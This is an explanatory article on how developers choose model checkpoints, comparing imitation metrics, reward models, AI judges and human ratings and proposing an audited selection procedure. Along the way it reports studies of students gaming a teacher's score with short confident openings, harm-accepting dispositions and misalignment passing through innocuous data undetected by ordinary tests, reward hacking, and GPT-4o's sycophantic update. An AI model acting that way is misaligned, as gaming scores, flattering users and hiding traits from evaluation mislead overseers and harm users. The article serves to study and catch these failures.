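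Lanzillotta and colleagues also report a case in which the teacher was less accurate than the students. On about 76,000 photographs of food, the teacher reached 71 percent accuracy, a student trained on its outputs 75 percent, and a student trained on the labels 82 percent. Ranking these students by closeness to the teacher would probably have put the worse one first. But a weak teacher can also produce the better student. On a smaller set of car photographs, the teacher reached only 55 percent, while the student trained on its outputs reached 74 percent and the one trained on the labels 70 percent.

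In a particle physics study, distilled students copied some of their teachers' specific mistakes. The task was to distinguish jets (sprays of particles in a detector) that came from top quarks from the far more common background jets. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained five small students from each of six teachers. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, students of the teacher that mistook it for a top-quark jet were more likely to make the same mistake.

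Distillation still removed many more of the students' mistakes than it added. The exception was the tenth of top-quark jets that the teacher gave the lowest probability of being top-quark jets. The teacher misclassified about half of these as background. Students trained without a teacher did better on them than the teacher did, and distillation pulled students toward the teacher's errors. Selection did not contribute to this, because Agarwal and colleagues kept the checkpoint that best fitted the true labels. Selecting the checkpoint closest to the teacher would have rewarded the copied errors too.

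All five students of the weakest teacher outperformed it, which they could do because they also learned from the true labels. A similarity score would have penalized them for every jet they classified better than the teacher.

In language models, a teacher's scores can even run against correctness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, had four teachers score a small student's own solutions to math problems. They measured how well the scores separated right solutions from wrong ones:

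$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\ell\mid\text{right}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\ell\mid\text{wrong}\right]$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average, over a solution's tokens, of the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If $I$ is positive, the teacher's scores favor correct solutions. For the strongest of the four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL, $I$ stayed negative throughout, and the student's accuracy on a math competition stayed near 2 percent. The best student came from a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, also trained with RL, whose $I$ started below zero and then recovered.

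The same experiments show that a score can reward brevity instead of reasoning. Some students learned to write a confident opening, such as "We are given the problem", and then stop. The teacher assigned those few tokens high probability, so the average score rose while accuracy fell sharply. Checking against an answer key revealed the failure immediately, but this check isn't available for open-ended requests.

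### Raters who like what the metric likes

A model that imitates its teacher's style can impress human judges as well as score high on similarity. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the imitators' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But targeted tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's style much more than its factual ability, and had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training answers didn't cover well.

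One wrong fact in an otherwise well-matched answer barely changes a token-averaged score, and a hurried reader may not check the fact if the text is fluent and well organized. If raters approve of a checkpoint that an imitation metric picked, their approval is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because the approval and the score may both reflect the same surface features.

The False Promise study is old, and newer distillation passes on real ability as well as style. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained three students on worked solutions from versions of Qwen3-32B, and all three improved on questions outside their training data. This improvement makes a copied fault harder to suspect. No newer study tests whether raters miss the same traits as a similarity metric, but Tang and Yen's experiments show how much ordinary automatic tests can miss.

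### Dispositions in correct answers

Tang and Yen trained two copies of the same teacher on 22 short scenarios, one to pursue a goal despite a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid the harm. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. They kept only correct answers, and both sets covered the same questions. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

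ManagerBench puts a model in charge of an operation where it must choose between its objective and the safety of people. The students' choices on this benchmark shifted toward their teacher's, even though no student shared its teacher's base model. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scored the students' own text, had a smaller effect in the same direction. The table shows how often each student avoided the harmful option.

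| Student and source of training | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's answers | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's scores only | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's answers | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's scores only | 33.4% | 42.5% |

The scores-only result is the most directly relevant to model selection, because a developer can use the same kind of score to rank candidates. Most of the effect came from the harm-accepting teacher. With an unmodified teacher as the scorer, the Qwen student avoided harm 35.5 percent of the time, almost the same as with the harm-avoiding teacher.

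Ordinary tests would not have distinguished these students. Those trained on the two teachers' answers had nearly the same accuracy on held-out knowledge questions (58 and 56 percent for Qwen, 64 percent each for Granite). Two standard tests of compliance with harmful requests also showed no consistent difference. A rater comparing answers to everyday questions would have had little basis for telling the students apart.

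Part of the signal came from the roughly 2 percent of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the Granite students by 64 percent and the gap between the Qwen students by 28 percent, compared with leaving out random positions. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap.

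Later preference training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Tang and Yen used DPO with general safety preferences to train students of both the harm-accepting teacher and the unmodified one. All became more likely to avoid harm, but the gap between the two Qwen students narrowed only from 14.6 to 12.8 points. For Granite, it fell from 16.6 to 7.0. A developer therefore can't count on the next stage of training to remove a disposition that a student learned from its teacher.

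The effect depended on the models. A second pair of teachers, built from a Mistral model, had weaker and less regular effects, and Granite students barely differed between the two Mistral teachers. Tang and Yen gave the teachers their dispositions on purpose, so the gaps don't show how much two ordinary teachers would differ.

### Traits in lists of numbers

A model can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that contains no words. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Researchers call this transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data *subliminal learning*.

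Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists. The student trained on those lists still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. When the training data was correct reasoning on grade-school math, the rate was about 8 percent, against less than 1 percent for the controls. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect on its preferences, which suggests that a model can't pick up the trait just by reading the lists.

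Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough imitation step can't move a student away from its teacher if both started from the same weights. For squared error, the reason fits in a few lines. Let $v$ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix $J$ describe how a change in weights alters the outputs on the imitation data. A student that takes one step toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights in proportion to $J^\top Jv$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

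$$v^\top J^\top J v=\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The data appears only in $J$, so the result holds for number lists as well as for text about owls. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, the student also improves a little on whatever the teacher learned.

The need for a shared starting point limits which models can pass traits to each other. In tests by Cloud and colleagues, number lists carried preferences between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialization, but generally not between unrelated models. Even with a shared start, susceptibility varies by model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that a Qwen model was the most susceptible of three and that a Ministral model hardly changed.

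Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect depended on the size of the small set of weights LoRA adds, and that it disappeared when training updated the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, 13 percent with no system prompt, and 1 percent under another. The original model's rate was 9 percent.

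The title of Cloud and colleagues' paper goes further than the evidence, since they also produced the effect in a small image classifier. The results show that number lists carry traits unreliably in language models. They are also a warning about evaluation, because raters using the wrong system prompt would have found nothing unusual about the student.

General measures of loss can also miss such a trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teachers with a favorite animal guided students that generated their own text. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. Training raised the students' loss on general text by a median of 0.43 to 0.47 nats per token and the controls' loss by about as much, so a developer could not have told from the loss alone which models had acquired the preference.

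The form of the comparison affects how much of a teacher's behavior a similarity score reflects. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned a task whose answer is four numbers. A student trained on the teacher's filtered text learned the format of the answer but none of the skill. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens learned more than the format. A metric that compares probabilities may therefore be sensitive to traits that a comparison with stored text would miss.

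### Can selection alone pass on a trait?

All these experiments trained a model on a teacher's text, probabilities or scores. None of them selected one of several finished checkpoints for its similarity to a teacher and then measured the teacher's traits in it, so the claim that selection alone can transfer a trait is an inference. For this to happen, the candidates must differ in the trait, and those with more of it must score higher.

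Candidates probably differ from one another. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) found that training on one sampled answer per prompt narrows the range of answers each student gives, but that separately trained students still vary considerably.

Studies that use the score to select training data provide evidence that it can track a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt. They told a judge to love a certain animal, but used it only to score the sequences, and picked the one whose likelihood under the judge rose most with that instruction. Fine-tuning the student on these picks raised its preference for cats by only 0.9 points compared with a control. DPO, which also used the lowest-ranked sequences as rejected answers, raised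 it by 5.5 points, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9.

Stricter selection from existing text can transmit more than a teacher's favorite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scores each preference pair by how much a chosen instruction increases a teacher's preference for the winning answer. The researchers used these scores to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, producing datasets that transmit flattery or misalignment. These traits can also pass to students unrelated to the teacher.

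Both methods subtract the score of a neutral model, which isolates the trait. A developer's similarity score doesn't subtract this baseline, so the trait's effect is mixed with everything else that affects the score. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this harder case. Their student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the reward was the likelihood the judge assigned to the text, one of the measures a developer might use to rank checkpoints. They compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals.

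Kim and Choi found a shift toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 percent and hardly affected the student's answers. The difference between the two judges made up only 0.4 to 4 percent of their total effect. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. The students also trained on the scores for 80 steps, whereas a developer who picks a checkpoint uses them once.

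The algebra of subliminal learning points the same way. Suppose the candidates scatter randomly around the weights the teacher started from, with displacement $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction. If closeness is the negative squared distance between a candidate's outputs and the teacher's, its covariance with movement toward the teacher is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left(-\lVert J(d-v)\rVert^2,\;v^\top d\right)=2\sigma^2\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0$$

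Candidates that score closer to the teacher should tend to share more of what it learned, even when the score is computed on unrelated text. But the correlation between the score and a given trait could be very weak, because a large model can vary in billions of other directions. At a correlation of 0.01, the closest of 100 candidates would on average be only 0.025 standard deviations above the mean candidate on that trait. Selection is more likely to matter for traits that show in the compared text, such as length, tone and refusals, because the correlation could be much higher.

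### Stopping before misalignment appears

Choosing an earlier checkpoint can also keep an unwanted trait out. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that has learned a narrow bad habit also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models to write insecure code and saved checkpoints along the way. Only two became broadly misaligned with both random seeds tested, and three more with one.

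In the seven runs with broad misalignment, the misalignment appeared late. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that an AI judge did not rate significantly worse than a matching model trained on secure code. Stopping there removed the detectable misalignment and kept an average of 93 percent of the task performance (skill at writing insecure code), with a range of 75 to 100 percent. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this checkpoint came at step 8 of 40.

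This stopping rule relied on 720 graded answers per model, and validation loss probably could not have replaced it. Each model saw every example only once, and O'Neill and colleagues found that longer training on new examples did not raise the loss. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its loss would likely have kept a late one, from after the misalignment had appeared. The reference answers were insecure code, so matching them more closely meant learning more of the habit that caused the misalignment.

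Early stopping failed when the training examples were closer to the behavior being tested. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models gave significantly more misaligned answers. Eleven had an earlier checkpoint that passed the test, but by that checkpoint each model had made less than 90 percent of its eventual progress on the training loss, and the average was 39 percent.

A model could pass the test and still have the trait. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of the early-stopped code models system prompts meant to bring out bad behavior. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the version trained on secure code and 74 percent for the fully trained version. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time under three such prompts, nearly as often as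 its fully trained version and about twice as often as the version trained on secure code.

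## Choosing by a reward model or an AI judge instead

The usual alternatives to an imitation metric are reward models and AI judges, like the one Schreiber and Goldstein used to detect misaligned checkpoints. Both score text the candidate has written, so neither has to penalize a good answer for using different words from the reference. But each learned what a good answer looks like from particular people or models, so selecting by its scores also selects for their preferences.

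### What the two scores reward

To select by reward model, a developer gives every candidate the same prompts, scores the answers with the reward model and keeps the candidate with the highest average score. InstructGPT's developers chose their SFT model this way. RewardRank instead measures how well a checkpoint ranks existing answers. Scoring takes little compute compared with generating the answers, but the developer first needs human comparisons to train the reward model, and these usually cover an earlier model's answers. If the same reward model then guides RL, its errors affect both the choice of starting point and the training.

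An AI judge needs no new human comparisons. It reads a prompt, the candidate's answer and a reference answer, and picks the better answer. The candidate's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which it beats the reference, with a tie counting as half a win.

This score can still tie the candidate to a teacher. Suppose the chance that the candidate wins is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=(q_c-q_t)+b\,(s_c-s_t)$$

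where $q_c$ and $q_t$ are the quality of the candidate's answer and the teacher's reference, $s_c$ and $s_t$ measure how closely each matches the judge's own style, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the weight the judge gives to that style. Let the teacher be the judge too, with $b=0.6$ and $s_t=1$. One candidate copies the teacher's style and is 0.3 points worse than the reference. Another has a style of its own and is 0.2 points better. An impartial judge would give them win rates of 43 and 55 percent. The teacher gives them 43 and 40 percent, so the worse candidate wins.

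Using an unrelated judge would fix this ranking, but using someone else's references would not, because that would shift $z$ by the same amount for both candidates.

Even with an impartial judge, the teacher's references influence the result. One more point of quality raises an answer's chance of winning by 23 percentage points if the answer is as good as the reference, but by only 3 if it is already three points better. Improvements therefore raise the win rate most on prompts where the candidate and the teacher are closely matched.

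The judge's choice is tied even more closely to the teacher when the judge treats the teacher's answer as the correct one, because a candidate that corrects the teacher's mistake may then lose credit. Such grading can work very well when the reference answers are reliable. In *InfoMem* (2026), an AI judge that saw the true answers agreed with a human annotator on 99.5 percent of answers in one test and 96.8 percent in another.

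### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

*Reward-model overoptimization* occurs when a model's reward keeps rising but the quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

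Best-of-$n$ sampling is the most relevant test here because it selects without training. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaked at the best of 10 answers, for example, the best of about 740 would be no better than a random answer. The team fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

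Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The same kind of change in the relationship between score and quality at extreme scores can make a wider search for checkpoints produce a worse pick. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because it would shrink the gain from selection without reversing it.

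Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training for four epochs instead of one changed nothing.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gain from selecting among up to 8,192 answers grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each tenfold increase in comparisons added less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The paper's theory also implies that a developer should select from more answers only as the number of comparisons grows, because a small set of comparisons isn't enough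 to identify the best answer in a very large pool.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model over four rounds, again with simulated labels and small models. Overoptimization shrank but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round.

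*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-$n$, but theory alone doesn't establish how soon the fall will appear. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, looked for it in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, scoring 32 answers per prompt by correctness. The answers in the top eighth of reward scores were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all involving the same programming test.

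Some of those failures were severe. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when the reward model chose from two answers and fell by 5.9 percentage points when it chose from 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the answer chosen from 32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 percentage points less accurate than a random one.

Gui and colleagues explain the difference with a curve, $Q(u)$, that gives the average quality of answers at each rank $u$ in the reward model's ordering. The winner's expected quality is

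$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

which can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ turns down somewhere. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, an extreme score still indicates a good answer. If a few errors are enormous, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error, and the winner's quality falls back toward the average. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of ranks almost half the time, so a small fault there can decide the result.

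Choosing among 30 checkpoints tests a reward model less severely than choosing among thousands of answers. Averaging over many prompts cancels isolated errors, but not a consistent preference, such as one for long answers, which would favor the most long-winded checkpoint on every prompt. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment that split human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. A language model trained against one of them stopped improving by the other's scores after about 150,000 samples.

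### Length, position and agreement with people

The preference for length can be strong. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RL to train models on three sets of preferences. On one set, built from human judgments of answers to web questions, longer answers accounted for 98 percent of the gain in reward. A model trained with a reward based only on length beat the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a model trained with the reward model. Simulated annotators judged both, and they may also have had a length bias. Picking the longest of eight answers without training improved the win rate on only one of the three sets, so training on length must have changed more than length.

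Recent AI judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges, including Llama, tended to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01. The two results are compatible because Norman and colleagues used existing answers, where useful detail and padding can offset each other, while *Judging the Judges* separated expanded answers from ones that had lost content.

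On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with human experts on 79 to 85 percent of the pairs in which the expert had a preference. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. This gap looks too large to come from the correction for chance alone, so the kappa figures probably also include pairs that experts called ties. Judges did better on questions with objectively correct answers, where the best judge reached a kappa of 0.88.

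Some judges also favor answers in one position, either first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, but with Qwen 3 8B the answer in the favored position won about 69 percent of the time. Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, so a consistent judge can still be biased. Showing the judge every pair in both orders reveals the bias.

A judge can also look useful because it recognizes which prompts are hard, even if it is poor at ranking answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with stored reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Selecting answers by these scores captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. About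 two thirds of pairs had tied scores. In a separate test, asking directly which of two answers was better raised the share captured from 21 to 61 percent, although some of the pairs were very easy.

Candidates normally answer the same prompts, so the lower correlation is the one that matters for choosing a checkpoint. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can still produce a useful ranking from a weak signal, as long as the signal's errors don't consistently favor one candidate.

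### When the judge is related to the teacher

One such error is a judge's preference for its own output or that of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that each favored its own output to some extent. Judges built on Qwen also mostly favored one another's output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can confuse this bias with real quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

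Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied a less obvious case, in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the candidate's training data. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students. The researchers calculated a leakage score for each pair of students. For each student, they measured how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the pair's two teachers, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' results. For a student with an average win rate of 50 percent, a result of 23.6 percent means a win rate of about 62 percent under its own teacher and about 38 percent under the other.

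For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the author of the training data:

| Relationship between judge and author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage when compared with each other, perhaps because the two teachers have similar preferences. Leakage was also much weaker, at 5.2 percent, when the teacher only supplied preferences for DPO. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage gradually, with no safe threshold.

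The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier was right 82 percent of the time about which of three students had written an answer. Much of the signal came from style and format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

The leakage score alone doesn't prove error, because two judges can disagree without either being wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on pairs that people had judged. It wrongly favored models trained on its family's output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Telling it to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

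These experiments compared students of different teachers, not checkpoints from one run. But if later checkpoints have picked up more of the teacher's style, a judge related to the teacher should favor them for it. The developer would then be using an imitation metric again, but this would be harder to notice without an explicit formula.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human reactions can mislead a developer too. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

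According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had experts talk with the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off", but they were concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It now treats behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release,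 even when the metrics look good.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, correctly concluded that OpenAI had given automatic tests and user trials more weight than the experts' judgment. The user trials recorded human reactions too, but these were quick reactions from many users, and OpenAI put them ahead of the unease of a few people who had spent longer with the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

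The case shows that good results on many tests are little evidence about a trait that none of them measures. It provides no direct evidence about imitation metrics, because OpenAI did not use one to approve the update. It also doesn't show that expert testers usually choose better than automatic scores. OpenAI explained this decision because it went badly, and its account leaves out how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

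### Comparing the signals

Cost is the main reason to use an AI judge. Suppose a developer compares 30 candidates with a fixed set of references on 500 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. At 1,500 tokens per judgment, the judge reads 45 million tokens. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens, so this would cost about $7 to $225. One person spending three minutes on each of the 15,000 pairs would need 750 hours.

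The agreement figures in the table come from different people and different answers, so they give only a rough idea of how the signals compare.

| Signal | Cost | Closeness to human judgment | Characteristic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | One pass over stored answers | Poor in InstructGPT when candidates differed in epochs | Wording and format of the references |
| Teacher's score of the candidate's text | Generating answers, plus one pass through the teacher | Little direct evidence | Teacher's habits and mistakes, repetitive loops |
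| Reward model | Generating and scoring answers, after collecting human comparisons | About 70% agreement with new labelers in InstructGPT | Length, errors at extreme scores |
| AI judge | Generating answers, plus the judge's fees | 79–85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, ties excluded | Position, length, style of related models |
| Answer key or task success | Generating answers or running rollouts | Close where the task has a clear goal | Neglect of anything the test omits |
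| Users' quick ratings | A trial with real users | Direct, but based on first reactions | Agreeable answers |
| Careful human comparison | Hundreds of hours for a large search | Direct, though InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time | Fluent style, the raters' own tastes |

A reward model, an AI judge and a hurried rater may all give high scores to the same long, polished answer, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is good. A second signal is most useful when it is likely to fail in a different way from the first. For example, checking against an answer key can catch a wrong result in a fluent answer.

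## A selection procedure that shows its own errors

A developer can narrow the candidates using signals that are quick to compute, then have people make the final choice. The procedure below does this, but it also shows raters one or two candidates that those signals rejected, because otherwise nobody would find out whether the best one was among them. Published pipelines rarely describe this step.

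1. Before looking at any scores, write down what the next stage needs, such as good first answers or wide coverage, and the smallest difference that would change the decision.
2. Keep the final checkpoint as a baseline. It takes no effort to choose, and Chang and colleagues found no rule that clearly beat it.
3. Use the imitation metric only to discard clear failures, such as a run whose loss has jumped by a nat or more.
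4. Have the remaining candidates write answers or perform rollouts, and score the results with an answer key, task success or an AI judge unrelated to the teacher. With robots, a repaired metric such as RACE can decide which checkpoints get rollouts, and interactive agents can continue recorded scenes, as in the Standardised Test Suite.
5. Send the best few to human raters, along with the baseline and one or two rejected candidates drawn at random. Hide which model wrote each answer, and vary the order.
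6. Put the choice in writing, then compare it with the baseline on prompts that played no part in making it.
7. Compare the behavior of the kept and rejected candidates, and publish a record of the selection.

The new prompts in step 6 must not be rewordings of the old ones. Some of the math examples that Chang and colleagues used were variants of one another, so 305 validation examples came from 244 original questions. They kept all the variants of a question together when they divided the data.

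If coverage matters most for the next stage, the evaluator only has to show that a candidate isn't clearly worse than the baseline. If the two are equally good, ruling out a candidate win rate of 45 percent or less takes about 620 comparisons, at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

### Scoring the filter on eight checkpoints

The table gives invented results for eight checkpoints from one run. Both win rates are against the final checkpoint, so its own win rates are 50 percent by definition. Developers can rarely afford human ratings of every checkpoint, but the table includes them so that the two filters can be scored.

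| Checkpoint | Validation loss | AI judge's win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 31% | 34% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 38% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.19 | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 1.21 | 51% | 48% |
| 6 | 1.24 | 53% | 55% |
| 7 | 1.27 | 55% | 52% |
| 8 (final) | 1.30 | 50% | 50% |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between checkpoint $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ checkpoints without ties, it is

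$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For loss and human win rate, the squared differences add up to 90, so the correlation is $1-540/504=-0.07$. For the AI judge they add up to 8, which gives 0.90.

The correlation for loss looks harmless largely because checkpoint 1 comes last in both orderings. Without that checkpoint, the correlation is −0.61, so loss ranks the plausible candidates in roughly the wrong order. It is therefore worth recalculating the correlation without the obvious failures. Correlations from small tables are also noisy. With eight candidates, two unrelated orderings have a correlation above 0.74 or below −0.74 about one time in twenty.

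A developer who plans to send a shortlist to raters needs to know whether it will contain the best candidate. Checkpoint 6 is fifth by loss and second by the AI judge, so a shortlist of three would include it only if the judge's ranking were used. One run can only establish whether the best candidate made the shortlist, so Kim and colleagues average over many runs to estimate the chance that it is in the top $k$. Drawing three of eight at random would include it 38 percent of the time, and a useful filter has to do better.

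In this table, selection regret is the best candidate's human win rate minus that of the candidate kept. Kim and colleagues also divide it by the gap between the best and worst candidates, here 21 points, to compare regret across tasks.

| Rule | Keeps | Best candidate in top three? | Regret | Share of the best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | Checkpoint 3 | No | 10 points | 0.48 |
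| AI judge | Checkpoint 7 | Yes | 3 points | 0.14 |
| Final checkpoint | Checkpoint 8 | – | 5 points | 0.24 |

With real ratings, chance makes regret look larger than it is. If all eight checkpoints were equally good and raters made 784 comparisons for each, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 2.4 points better than the final one. Picking the best checkpoint with half of the comparisons and measuring its win rate with the other half removes this error.

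### Auditing the rejected candidates

Suppose the developer had sent raters the three checkpoints with the lowest loss (3, 4 and 5) and the final checkpoint as a baseline. The raters would have preferred the baseline, and the developer would have kept it without learning that checkpoints 6 and 7 were better. Adding one checkpoint drawn at random from the four rejected ones would have given a 50 percent chance of including 6 or 7. Adding two would have raised that chance to 83 percent.

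The candidate to audit has to be drawn at random from those that missed the shortlist. Auditing the one that narrowly missed only tests where the cutoff lies, and wouldn't reveal a filter that ranks the best candidates near the bottom.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general *selective labels problem*, in which the data for judging a decision system come from the system's own decisions. Banks face it because they never learn whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), properly testing a correction for this problem requires a random sample that includes rejected applicants, which means making loans the bank expects to lose money on. Auditing a rejected checkpoint, by contrast, takes only some of the raters' time.

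Medical researchers have worked out how to use such a sample. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan that looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. But doctors biopsied only one in ten patients with normal scans, so the scan probably missed about 50 cases, and its true detection rate is about 57 percent.

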